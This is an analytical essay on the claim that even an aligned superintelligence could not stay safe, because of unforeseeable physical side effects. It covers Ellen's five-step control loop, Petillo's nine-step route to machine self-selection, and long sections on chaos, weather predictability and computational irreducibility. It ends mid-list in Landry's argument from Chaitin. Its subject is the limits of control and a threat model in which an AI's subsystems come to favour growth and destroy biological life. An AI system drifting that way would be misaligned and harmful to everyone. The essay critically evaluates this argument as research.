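# Unpredictable physical side effects and whether an aligned AI could stay safe

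## What does the argument claim, and what must it prove?

Some writers on AI safety argue that a superintelligence would eventually wipe people out even if it wanted to protect them. A superintelligence here means an AI far more capable than any human but still bound by the laws of physics and computation. Such an AI would run factories, power plants and computers, all of which have side effects on their surroundings. These writers claim that no system can foresee all of these effects, that some will be deadly, and that good intentions don't help against a danger nobody foresaw.

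A side effect is a physical change that an AI's operation causes without aiming at it. People have caused many such changes themselves. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they don't burn easily and aren't poisonous. Researchers only worked out more than forty years later that the gases rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Similarly, an AI that makes computer chips on every continent might vent a trace gas that passed every test it thought to run. Sixty years later, the gas might be found to have affected soil bacteria in a way that none of those tests covered, and that neither the AI nor the people who built it wanted.

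The argument concerns an aligned AI, meaning one that has goals that include keeping people alive and well, and acts on them. Most research on AI risk is about how to build such an AI. Will Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, lists four things that have to go right on the usual view. Developers have to know how to instil goals in an AI reliably, and how to choose goals they can live with. The goals also have to suit humanity at large. Finally, people have to use the safe systems, without a reckless rival's system displacing them. Proponents of the argument from side effects grant all four and add a fifth requirement, that a system which starts out safe must stay safe, at scale and over the long term. They claim that no system could meet this requirement.

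### Where the argument comes from

Doubts about whether AI can be controlled in principle predate this argument. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gathered evidence from several fields that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". But incomplete control may be enough, as when a pilot lands an aeroplane in gusty air without fully controlling it.

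The version about side effects is mostly the work of Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher. It reached AI safety researchers through Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry a mentor and has led projects at AI Safety Camp, where small teams spend a few months on questions of AI risk. In the post *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (June 2023), Ellen credits Landry with all of the technical reasoning and compares safe AI to the perpetual motion machine, which inventors pursued for centuries although physics rules it out. If safe AI is also impossible, trying harder won't help, and someone should look for the contradiction. The post doesn't state that contradiction formally, because Ellen left out formal reasoning to keep it short.

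Petillo's summary, which Ellen helped edit, followed in March 2024 and broke the argument into nine steps. Petillo takes no position on whether the argument is true. In June 2025, researchers met for three days at the University of Louisville for HorizonOmega's *Limits to Control Workshop*. Participants included Landry, Yampolskiy and Anders Sandberg, a longtime Oxford researcher. Sandberg gave a talk on theoretical limits to control, with the question "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" in its title.

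### Five steps of control

To prevent a harm, an aligned AI has to act physically. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen describes this work as a five-step loop that the AI must keep repeating, and claims that each step has a limit.

1. Detect. The AI takes in signals from its surroundings and from its own hardware. But sensors sit in particular places while effects spread everywhere, noise swamps weak signals over distance, and the AI has to throw information away in order to store the rest.
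2. Model. From the signals it builds a picture of its environment. The environment contains the AI and a great deal besides, so the picture must leave things out. The AI also keeps learning, which means that a complete model would include code it will only acquire later, from inputs it hasn't yet received.
3. Simulate. It runs the model forward to see where the effects lead. Ellen appeals here to chaos (dynamics in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially) and to computational irreducibility (the property of a process whose outcome nobody can find with substantially less computation than running it). Effects may also spread faster than the AI can compute them.
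4. Compare. It checks the simulated effects against reference values for what people need. Somebody has to decide which effects count and how to weigh them, and Ellen likens the sorting to the knapsack problem, the puzzle of packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, for which nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast in every case.
5. Correct. It acts on the world to cancel the bad effects. Time passes between measuring and acting, the AI's machinery reaches only some places, and every correction causes changes of its own, which then come back in through the sensors.

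Ellen poses nearly all of these limits as questions for academics ("to what extent", "can it") and says only that dozens of known impossibility results "seem applicable". So the list is closer to a research programme than to a set of findings. Of the steps, comparing looks the easiest if the aim is bare survival. Under Ellen's later definition, in *Limits to Control* (2025), an AI is safe when the ambient conditions it causes stay within the range that humans need to survive. Checking the air for oxygen or the water for arsenic doesn't require settling a dispute about values.

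Ellen adds that the failures compound from step to step. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps handles 99% of the effects that reach it. Together they handle 0.99⁵, or about 95%, and about 5% get through. This arithmetic holds for a single pass if the misses at different steps are independent. But the 5% is a share of all effects, and most effects of most things are harmless. An AI that cared about survival would presumably look hardest for the lethal ones, so the 5% that got through might include few or none of them.

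Ellen accepts that "any method of control is incomplete" but doesn't rest the case on that alone. The test in *The Control Problem* is whether more control is possible than is necessary, which seems to me the right test. The five limits all concern how much control is possible, and the post has much less on how much survival requires.

### Two different conclusions

Ellen draws two conclusions that need different support. Below, p(T) is the probability that an AI has caused human extinction within T years of its introduction.

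Uncontainability is the claim that no method can guarantee that this probability stays within a chosen bound X over the long term. The guarantee is statistical, so an AI could meet it without predicting anything exactly, as long as someone could soundly show that p(T) ≤ X. Convergence is the much stronger claim that p(T) approaches 1 as T grows, and that nothing could alter this trend.

Convergence is a claim about what will happen, while uncontainability is about what anyone can establish. An AI could be uncontainable yet harmless if the real risk were one in a trillion but nobody could show it. Ellen uses the precautionary principle to argue that uncontainability alone is reason enough never to build such a system. The strength of this argument depends on the risk threshold X, which Ellen leaves as "some reasonable" percentage. If X is close to zero, hardly any technology would pass, and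 neither would a future without AI, since nobody can guarantee that the risk from pandemics and wars is that low. If X is 5%, it is a bold claim that no method could ever guarantee a risk below it.

The argument for what Ellen calls substrate-needs convergence is that selection over time favours the parts of an AI whose effects sustain machines, and that these effects make the Earth uninhabitable for living things. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts, concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it. The claim covers machinery that keeps learning and can maintain and replace its own parts without human help, so it excludes an AI that depends on human workers for spare parts.

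One early commenter on Ellen's post imagined robots deciding to turn the Earth into a giant foundry, and pointed out that they would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replied that the theory is about effects that the machinery mostly doesn't track, so what the robots decide is irrelevant. This answers the objection about the foundry, but not the commenter's other complaint, that the post presents a plausible scenario as logically inevitable.

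A risk of one in a billion per year also converges on certainty if it runs forever, but over 500 years it comes to about one in two million, so we can't tell whether convergence is alarming without knowing the rate. Ellen says that "long term" means infinite time in theory but "decades to centuries" in practice, and in the 2025 definitions it means hundreds of years. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among the machine parts would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen gives reasons why this might happen fast, for instance that factories can reproduce hardware in days to months while humans take decades, but gives no calculation that leads to the figure of 500.

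### Petillo's nine steps

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the route to convergence as follows:

1. Any system, a superintelligence included, has fundamental limits on how fully it can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even the AI can't foresee.
3. Among these effects, some newly learned or newly built subsystems will come to favour growth more than the AI intended.
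4. Evolutionary selection favours such subsystems over those that serve the original goals.
5. To protect its original goals against this pressure, the AI would need more control than any system of any type can have.
6. Over time, subsystems that serve their own needs with maximum efficiency replace the others in growing proportion.
7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
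8. Self-sustaining artificial systems have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore gives way to the pressure to expand, and in the long run destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values its engineers gave it.

Petillo sets out to show that this is plausible, and leaves open whether it is likely. The argument depends most on step 5, which several readers who discussed the post called the main crux. Step 5 answers Ellen's test by claiming that necessary control exceeds possible control. Petillo says that proving this is beyond the scope of the post and offers an analogy. Some systems are like a gas in a box, where the chaotic motions of the atoms average out and the pressure is easy to predict. Others are like three bodies orbiting each other, where small errors in the model grow exponentially. Step 5 is more plausible if the world that an AI has to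 manage is mostly of the three-body kind, but Petillo doesn't show that it is.

A reader asked in the comments for a link to the proof of step 5. The reply didn't include one, but explained that the proof would use an unfamiliar analytical language and that people needed to grasp the overall shape of the argument first. Another reader objected that the AI in the story must be an incompetent superintelligence, since it hasn't put enough effort into watching for these effects and correcting them. Petillo agreed that the AI's competence falls short of the task, but said this is only because the task is categorically impossible, so more effort wouldn't help. That reply is consistent, but it assumes step 5, which the reader doubted.

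### The state of the formal work

Landry has a formal version, written in a mixture of computer programs and a precise analytical language of his own, but other researchers can't readily check it. Ellen (2024) acknowledges this in *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* and adds that nobody has yet written a theorem in mathematical notation that proves uncontainability from empirically sound premises. Ellen wrote the post to find people to help build one. Explaining the model to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation.

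The model takes its name from hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one bit changes about half the bits of the output, in no visible pattern. Sandberg proposes using simple functions on strings of bits to represent the AI and the system that keeps it aligned. Each function has a circuit complexity (roughly, how many logic gates it takes to compute) and a "hashiness", meaning how much it mixes information. The mathematical question is when one function can keep the other's output within a desired set. The more an AI's effects resemble a hash of its actions, the less a simpler controller can steer them.

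Even a clean theorem about such functions would not establish how hash-like the physical effects of real machinery are, which is an empirical question. The theorem would also cover only uncontainability, and Ellen's plan left convergence for a later stage.

Thibaud Veron, Aybars Kocoglu, Ellen, Landry and Sandberg worked on the model from January to April 2025. The camp's report, *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025), describes the project as "a first, exploratory step". It says the team wanted to know whether the resources needed for control grow linearly with the difficulty of the task, grow exponentially, or jump abruptly at some threshold, but it gives no answer. HorizonOmega listed a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron as forthcoming in time for the June workshop. As of December 2026 it doesn't seem to have come out, so there is no result to assess.

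### The premises, one by one

Without a theorem, the argument has to stand on its premises as people state them in prose. Put as tightly as the sources allow, the case for uncontainability needs these four:

1. A superintelligence's operation has physical effects that it cannot foresee.
2. Some of those effects could kill everyone.
3. The AI could not be sure of detecting and correcting the lethal ones in time.
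4. No method can show that the chance of a lethal effect going uncorrected, added up over centuries, stays below an acceptable bound.

Convergence also requires lethal effects to keep arising, at a rate that never dwindles, until one succeeds. Selection among the machine's parts is supposed to sustain that rate.

Premise 1 is almost certainly true, but it proves almost nothing on its own. Nobody can foresee where each bubble will form when a kettle boils, and that unpredictability is harmless. Adding premise 2 isn't enough either. A gas company can't foresee which of its pipes will leak next, and a leak can kill a household, but the company adds a strong smell to the gas so that people usually notice a leak before the gas explodes.

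The first three premises together don't prove the conclusion. A large comet, for example, could arrive from the outer solar system with too little warning for anyone to deflect it, and it could kill everyone. Astronomers can still say that the chance of this in any given century is far below one in ten thousand, because the Earth and Moon carry a long record of past impacts. Defenders of the argument have a good reply, that no such record exists for superintelligent machinery. A bound on its risk has to come from something else, such as physical limits on how much the AI builds, heats or releases. Premise 4 says that no other source can provide such a bound, which is a far stronger claim than that the future is hard to predict.

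Chaos, computational irreducibility and Rice's theorem (a result about questions on program behaviour that no algorithm can always answer) all bear on premise 1. The next three sections cover them. None of them concerns death, repair or the size of a risk, so premises 2 to 4 need a different kind of evidence, which the later sections examine.

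## How far ahead can chaotic physical systems be predicted?

Chaos affects the third step of Ellen's loop, where the AI runs its model of the world forward. Weather is the usual example. If meteorologists start two simulations of the atmosphere with winds that differ by less than any instrument could detect, a few weeks later one may have a storm over Ireland and the other clear skies. Both simulations follow the same fixed rules, with no randomness, but under those rules tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

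The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate of that growth. If a forecast starts with a small error δ, then after a time t the error is about

δ × e^(λt)

The system is chaotic if λ is positive. Errors die away if λ is negative, as in a pendulum with friction, which ends up hanging straight down no matter how badly someone measured its first swing.

Now let Δ be the error that ruins the forecast, so that a guess from the system's long-run statistics would do just as well. Setting δ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

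T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring k times more precisely replaces δ with δ/k, which adds (ln k)/λ to the horizon, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount of time. Suppose errors double every day (λ ≈ 0.69 per day) and the starting error is a thousandth of the size that ruins the forecast. The forecast lasts about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it to about twenty days, and instruments a million times more precise to about thirty. A one-year forecast would need a starting error 2³⁶⁵ (about 10¹¹⁰) times smaller than the size that ruins it, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

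The formula is approximate because errors grow faster on some days than on others and stop growing once they are as large as the system's normal fluctuations. Choosing a stricter Δ usually shortens the horizon only a little, because the horizon depends on the logarithm of Δ.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, applied this to a superintelligence with unlimited computing power. More computing shrinks the rounding errors in a simulation, but it doesn't remove the errors that come from finite instruments, outside disturbances, theories untested in the relevant conditions, or heat and quantum effects at small scales. They conclude that for some tasks the best possible performance is low, even for a superintelligence. Their employer, the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with games. Almost anyone can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so nobody can do better.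 Chess left plenty of room for improvement, and machines have beaten the best humans since 1997. Pinball differs from both, according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), because after a few bounces nobody can plan the next move, however intelligent they are.

Heninger and Johnson found this somewhat reassuring, because an AI may have more trouble manipulating a person it can't predict precisely. Ellen sees the same mathematics as a reason for alarm.

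### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) analyzes pinball in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm. The ball moves without friction and bounces off the disks perfectly. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and the bounce turns its path by 2θ. Now take a second ball that starts a tiny distance db to one side, moving in the same direction. It strikes at a slightly different angle, and the difference dθ satisfies db = R cos θ dθ. After the bounce the two paths point in directions that differ by 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting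 for dθ gives a new separation of

2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows to about 0.00006 mm after four bounces and 0.04 mm after eight, which is still thinner than most human hairs. After twelve bounces it is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk dead centre while the other missed it. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, since ln 1000 / ln 5 is 4.3.

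A player whose camera locates the ball to a hundredth of a millimetre can foresee between four and five bounces. An AI that located it to the width of an atom would have instruments 100,000 times better, and would get about seven bounces more. That is a real advantage, but a small one for so much precision. (Professional players mostly avoid the problem by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the board.)

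### Why some error always remains

Heninger sets the minimum uncertainty in the ball's position at the width of an atom and says that nobody could measure it more precisely, even in theory, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. It says that the uncertainty in an object's position times the uncertainty in its momentum is at least ħ/2, where ħ is a physical constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. So the more precisely someone measures the ball's position, the less definite its speed becomes, and the uncertainty in its speed soon makes its later position uncertain too.

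For a whole pinball, though, the uncertainty principle sets a limit much smaller than the width of an atom. Momentum is mass times velocity, so a steel ball of 80 grams needs only a tiny spread in velocity to satisfy the principle. If the ball rolls at a metre per second, the best compromise between position and velocity leaves an uncertainty of around 10⁻¹⁷ m. Physicists already track the heavy mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors to better than the width of an atom. Atoms jiggle on the surfaces of the ball and the disks, so the width of an atom is a reasonable engineering limit rather than a fundamental one.

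Correcting this has a modest effect on the result. A floor ten million times lower raises the number of predictable bounces from 12 to about 22. Because that number grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, better measurement adds little, and the conclusion doesn't depend on exactly where the floor lies.

Quantum uncertainty limits prediction much sooner for lighter objects. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012), Albrecht and Phillips calculated how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty alone decides which ball a billiard ball hits next. In their formula, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 1 + 2l/r per collision, where l is the distance between collisions and r is the radius of a ball. For balls with a radius of 3 cm that roll a metre between collisions, the factor is about 68, and roughly eight collisions are enough. For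 molecules in air or water, the calculated number of collisions is below one, so a molecule's path can't be predicted even as far as its next collision.

Heninger argues that a superintelligence couldn't do better by treating the ball as a quantum object from the start. The ball's wave function, which gives the probability of finding it in each place, begins as a narrow packet and spreads at the same rate as the classical error. After a dozen or so bounces, it covers the whole board, so even a perfect calculation would give only probabilities for where the ball will turn up.

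Some physicists suspect that the world is deterministic and that quantum probabilities reflect something hidden. Even if they are right, prediction would still fail because tiny errors grow so quickly. According to *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025), about 16 collisions between billiard balls turn an error of 10⁻³⁵ m into complete uncertainty about a ball's direction. This is the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to stop applying.

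### Where the two-week limit on weather comes from

Unlike a pinball, which has one rate of error growth, the atmosphere has many, because small features change faster than large ones. A thunderstorm can form and die in an afternoon, while a large weather system lasts for days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz saw that this could put a finite limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted, even with arbitrarily good instruments. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that some fluids obey exact laws, but no observer could tell them apart from fluids that behave randomly.

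Lorenz reasoned that errors in small features spread to larger ones, and that the smaller the feature, the faster its errors double. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters who observe only the large weather systems can predict seven days ahead. Observing the next size down adds three and a half days, because errors there grow twice as fast, and the size below that adds one and three quarters. The total approaches fourteen days but never passes it, however fine the observations. In ordinary chaos, every tenfold improvement in the observations adds the same amount of time, whereas here each one adds less than the last. Many meteorologists use the name "butterfly effect" only for this stronger claim.

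Lorenz's model was crude. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that critics mainly object to its combining the equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy spectrum that doesn't fit them at the scale of large weather systems. The spectrum describes how the wind's energy divides between large and small features, and whether predictability has a finite limit depends on it. If energy falls off faster than the third power as features shrink, there is no finite limit. In the real atmosphere, it falls off at about the third power for features larger than roughly 400 km and more slowly for smaller ones, so the case for a finite limit depends on the smaller features.

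Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees the eventual loss of predictability but doesn't give the rate, which has to come from models. The familiar figure of two weeks is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. At that rate, an error doubles almost three times in two weeks and becomes about seven times larger. Later estimates that Vonich and Hakim collect are only a little longer. One estimate is about 15 days in the middle latitudes if forecasters could cut today's starting errors tenfold. Others, from detailed simulations with almost perfect starting data, are 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

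Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether better measurements eventually stop extending forecasts. They used ICON, a conventional model that solves the physical equations of the atmosphere, to run small groups of 45-day forecasts from slightly different starting states. They did this for ten sizes of starting error, from today's typical level down to a thousandth of it. They defined the forecast horizon as the time when the spread between the runs reached a quarter of its eventual maximum. At first the horizon lengthened steadily as the errors shrank, as the simple formula predicts. Below about a tenth of today's error, the gains became smaller, and the horizon levelled out at 12 to 13 days.

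In the most detailed version of ICON, with grid points 2.5 km apart, the energy in the differences between runs with the smallest starting errors grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mostly where rain was falling. The errors then spread outward from the storm clouds, and after two days their growth slowed to about one doubling a day. Today's starting errors are about ten times too large for the butterfly effect to dominate, so it isn't what usually ruins forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a compatible conclusion from simulations of two winter storms, in which most of the initial error was in the large features. Forecasters could still gain several days before reaching Lorenz's limit.

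### AI weather models and the challenge to the limit

Since 2022 or so, neural networks have matched or beaten the conventional models at forecasts of up to ten days. They are trained on about forty years of reconstructed weather, and then run on a tiny fraction of the computing power that conventional models need. Their results have also reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

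Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, to look for starting states that lead to long, accurate forecasts. They ran GraphCast forward from the recorded weather and compared the forecast with what actually happened. Then they calculated how much each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers to reduce it, and tried again. They repeated this process for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. At ten days, the average error fell by 86%, and the worst case improved by 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted longer forecasts of 32 days. These stayed useful by the standard measure until day 27.5, and some skill remained until day 33.

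This was meant to show that a starting state exists that gives an accurate forecast for a month. It can't be used to make real forecasts, because it requires knowing the weather being forecast. If Lorenz is right about a two-week limit, no such starting state should exist, but Vonich and Hakim apparently found dozens. They suggested that errors in small features may have only a weak effect on large ones.

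But the adjustments might have compensated for GraphCast's own faults rather than corrected errors in the recorded weather. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a Huawei network with a different design. Some of the improvement carried over, with the error at four days falling by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

There was already reason to doubt that such networks could settle the question. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig started Pangu-Weather from states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement error. After three days, the energy in the differences had only about tripled and was five orders of magnitude smaller than in ICON. In 2026 they extended the test to six AI models and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent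 way. Some showed no fast early growth, as if better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others showed it only because of numerical noise, which disappeared in two of them when the researchers switched from graphics chips to ordinary processors.

So either the networks miss a butterfly effect that the atmosphere has, or the physics-based models exaggerate it. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that favours the first explanation. They used a toy system of 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones, whose equations are known to produce a butterfly effect, and trained twelve networks of the same design on different selections of its data. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, missed the butterfly effect, and its Lyapunov exponent was about an eighth of the true value. Yet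 it forecast the slow variables about seven times better than a network trained on everything. A network can therefore forecast well and still give a badly wrong impression of how predictable the underlying system is. Real weather records also leave out the small, fast features, so networks trained on them probably miss the butterfly effect too.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the step shortened, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and the time over which forecasts stayed useful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This evidence is weaker because a model that takes 24 times as many steps can add more errors of its own.

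Newer networks that produce a range of possible forecasts haven't clearly fixed the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, made 50 five-day forecasts with each of four such networks. In all four, errors moved from small features to large ones, as they should. Chen and colleagues also report that the networks do not reproduce the fast early growth well. The clearest case is a version of NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, in which the small-scale differences between forecasts started out too small and did not grow. In the other three, these differences started near their maximum, which left little room for fast growth.

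Vonich and Hakim now say that their later results cast doubt on their earlier reading of the 30-day result. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights to fit the known weather. Over ten days and 36 starting dates, this cut the error by 76%. Adjusting only the starting state cut it by 79%, and adjusting both cut it by 80%. Since adjusting the model worked almost as well as adjusting the starting state, a good fit doesn't show that the starting state was what needed fixing. Making a separate adjustment for each day of the forecast cut the error by 87%, which led Vonich and Hakim to ask how much of the fit was real skill and how much was tailoring to the known weather.

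On balance, the evidence still favours a limit of two to three weeks for predicting day-to-day weather. But almost all of that evidence comes from physics-based simulations, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from nearly the same state.

The dispute matters little for the argument about superintelligence. If Lorenz was wrong and errors never grow faster than they do in today's forecasts, doubling once a day, cutting the starting error a billionfold would extend the forecast horizon by 30 days. In Vonich and Hakim's adjusted forecasts, errors doubled only every 5.8 days, and at that rate the same improvement would add about six months. Ellen's argument concerns decades to centuries, far beyond any plausible horizon for predicting the exact state of the weather.

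### What chaos proves about side effects

An AI that runs power plants and data centres heats the air around them. Within weeks, that heat changes which days it rains thousands of kilometres away, and no amount of intelligence would let the AI predict those changes decades in advance. So the first premise of the case for uncontainability, that a superintelligence's operation has physical effects it can't foresee, holds for at least one planet-wide system, the atmosphere.

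The chaotic systems an AI might disturb differ enormously in how fast their errors grow. AI Impacts estimates that small errors in the slow churning of the Earth's mantle probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably, so chaos there hardly limits a forecast for the next few centuries. In networks of neurons, small errors typically grow appreciably in under a second. Food webs with many species are probably chaotic too, but ecologists have trouble telling chaos in the populations from the effects of a chaotic environment. Anyone who claims that chaos makes a particular side effect unpredictable therefore has to show that the system is chaotic and that its errors grow fast enough to matter.

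The unpredictable details of a chaotic system may not affect whether people survive. Nobody could have predicted the path of a single chlorofluorocarbon molecule through the atmosphere, but chemists could foresee the damage to the ozone layer once they understood the chemistry, so chaos isn't why the damage came as a surprise. Similarly, nobody can predict which bacterium will meet which molecule of the imagined trace gas that harms soil bacteria, but a laboratory can test whether the gas is harmful to them if someone thinks of running the test. Failing to think of it is a serious danger, but it is separate from chaos, and greater intelligence should reduce it.

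Chaos would be a more direct threat if a tiny disturbance could determine whether the planet stayed habitable. Heninger and Johnson note that some chaotic systems can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start, and that even their long-run statistics may then be unpredictable, whereas averages such as those of climate are often predictable. Petillo's comparison with three orbiting bodies shows how errors could grow in such a system. To make this an argument about extinction, someone would have to identify a system of this kind on Earth and show that an AI's side effects could tip it.

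## Does computational irreducibility leave an AI no choice but to wait and see?

Chaos limits prediction because nobody can measure the state of the world exactly. Even an AI that could, and that knew every law of physics, might fail to foresee the effects of its factories, because working out what happens next might take as much computation as the events themselves. This is the worry behind computational irreducibility, which Ellen also invokes at the simulation step of the control loop.

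The idea of computational irreducibility comes from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the company that makes the software Mathematica. In the early 1980s he began running very simple programs and found that some behave in extremely complicated ways.

### Rule 30 by hand

Many of these programs are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each of which is 0 or 1. To get the next row, look at each cell together with its left and right neighbours, and find the cell's new value in a table. There are 256 possible tables, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. This is Rule 30:

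| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The bottom line, 00011110, is 30 in binary.)

Start with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The cell to the left of the 1 has the neighbourhood 001, so it becomes 1. The 1 itself has 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right has 100 and becomes 1. The next row is therefore 111. Its middle cell now has the neighbourhood 111, so it becomes 0. The first six rows look like this:

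```
row 0:      1
row 1:     111
row 2:    11001
row 3:   1101111
row 4:  110010001
row 5: 11011110111
```

The middle column so far reads 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and further down it looks like a series of coin flips.

A shortcut is a way to find a cell in row one million without filling in the rows above it. Some rules have obvious shortcuts. Under Rule 254, a cell becomes 1 if it or either neighbour is 1, so a single 1 grows into a solid block, and row n is 2n + 1 ones. For Rule 30, filling in every row down to the millionth takes about a trillion look-ups. Wolfram hypothesises that rules like Rule 30 have no general shortcut, so finding the cell takes roughly that much work.

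But even Rule 30 is predictable in places. From row 2 onwards, every row begins 1, 1, 0. The fourth digit then has the neighbourhood 100 or 101. The table turns 100 into 1 and 101 into 0, so this digit flips at every step. It is 0 in even rows and 1 in odd rows, so it is 0 in row one million. Wolfram calls such exceptions pockets of computational reducibility, and says every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them.

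### What has a proof, and how this differs from chaos

Wolfram's hypothesis about the complicated-looking rules rests mainly on computer experiments. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, Rule 110, when they wrote *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Rule 110 can run any computer program encoded in its starting row, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour.

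They also point out that the definition of irreducibility is loose, because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different machines or how large a saving counts as a real shortcut. In Rule 110, for instance, some patterns can never appear after the first few steps. Leaving these out shrinks the look-up table for blocks of 21 cells to about 3% of its full size, but the work still grows with the number of steps.

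Computer scientists proved in the 1960s that some computations can't be sped up substantially. But the proof concerns the worst case over all possible inputs, so it doesn't show that Rule 30 is irreducible when it starts from a single 1, let alone that a river or a forest is. To extend the claim from automata to nature, Wolfram relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is an unproven conjecture about the world. It holds that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other system's.

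Irreducibility and chaos are separate problems, and a system can have one without the other. Repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole part each time, is chaotic because an error in the starting number doubles at every step. But if the starting number is exactly 1/7, the sequence cycles through 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. After a million steps it must be at 2/7, since a million leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. An exact starting value makes this sequence easy to predict, whereas Rule 30's starting row is already exact and predicting later rows still takes a lot of computation.

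A predictor doesn't necessarily have to wait for an irreducible process to unfold. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of computational steps for a prediction, but the predictor may complete those steps much faster than the process does. If something in the soil followed Rule 30 at one step a day, a laptop could simulate the next century of it in a few seconds. Prediction becomes difficult when the process has far more parts than the computer and they change just as quickly. A cubic metre of air contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, each of which collides with others billions of times a second, and no computer made of atoms could keep up with all of them.

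### What Wolfram concludes about AI

In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) argues that people can't write rules that ensure an AI will "never do anything bad" if the behaviour of the AI or its environment is irreducible, since surprises would always be possible. The only systematic way to avoid this is to build a system that isn't irreducible, which can't use the full power of computation. A more capable AI would face the same problem. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that an AI's computations are at most as sophisticated as those of the natural system it is trying to predict, so it can't systematically predict the outcome without working through the steps.

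This sounds like Ellen's case for uncontainability, but Wolfram concedes that people can still be sure of particular features of an irreducible system, as with the fourth digit of Rule 30. He rules out a guarantee that an AI will never do anything bad. Ellen's definition of safety is much narrower, covering only the conditions that humans need to survive. Wolfram's argument doesn't settle whether people can be sure those conditions will hold.

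In an interview excerpted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Joe Walker asked Wolfram whether irreducibility makes a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram said yes, but the reason he gave was that people don't agree on what they want AIs to be like. That disagreement is a problem for alignment in general, but hardly for the goal of keeping people alive.

### Landry's argument from Chaitin

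Landry has a more ambitious argument, which is meant to show that prediction fails even in a simplified world where everything is deterministic and the AI knows the complete state. It draws on the work of Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who studied the shortest programs that produce a given result. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chaitin proved that no general method can tell whether a program could be shorter. Most programs are already as short as they can be.
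2. If a program can't be shortened, there is no quicker way to find its outcome than to do all the computation.
3. An AI's predictions run inside the world they are about, on the same physical material, so the AI has no computing advantage over that world.
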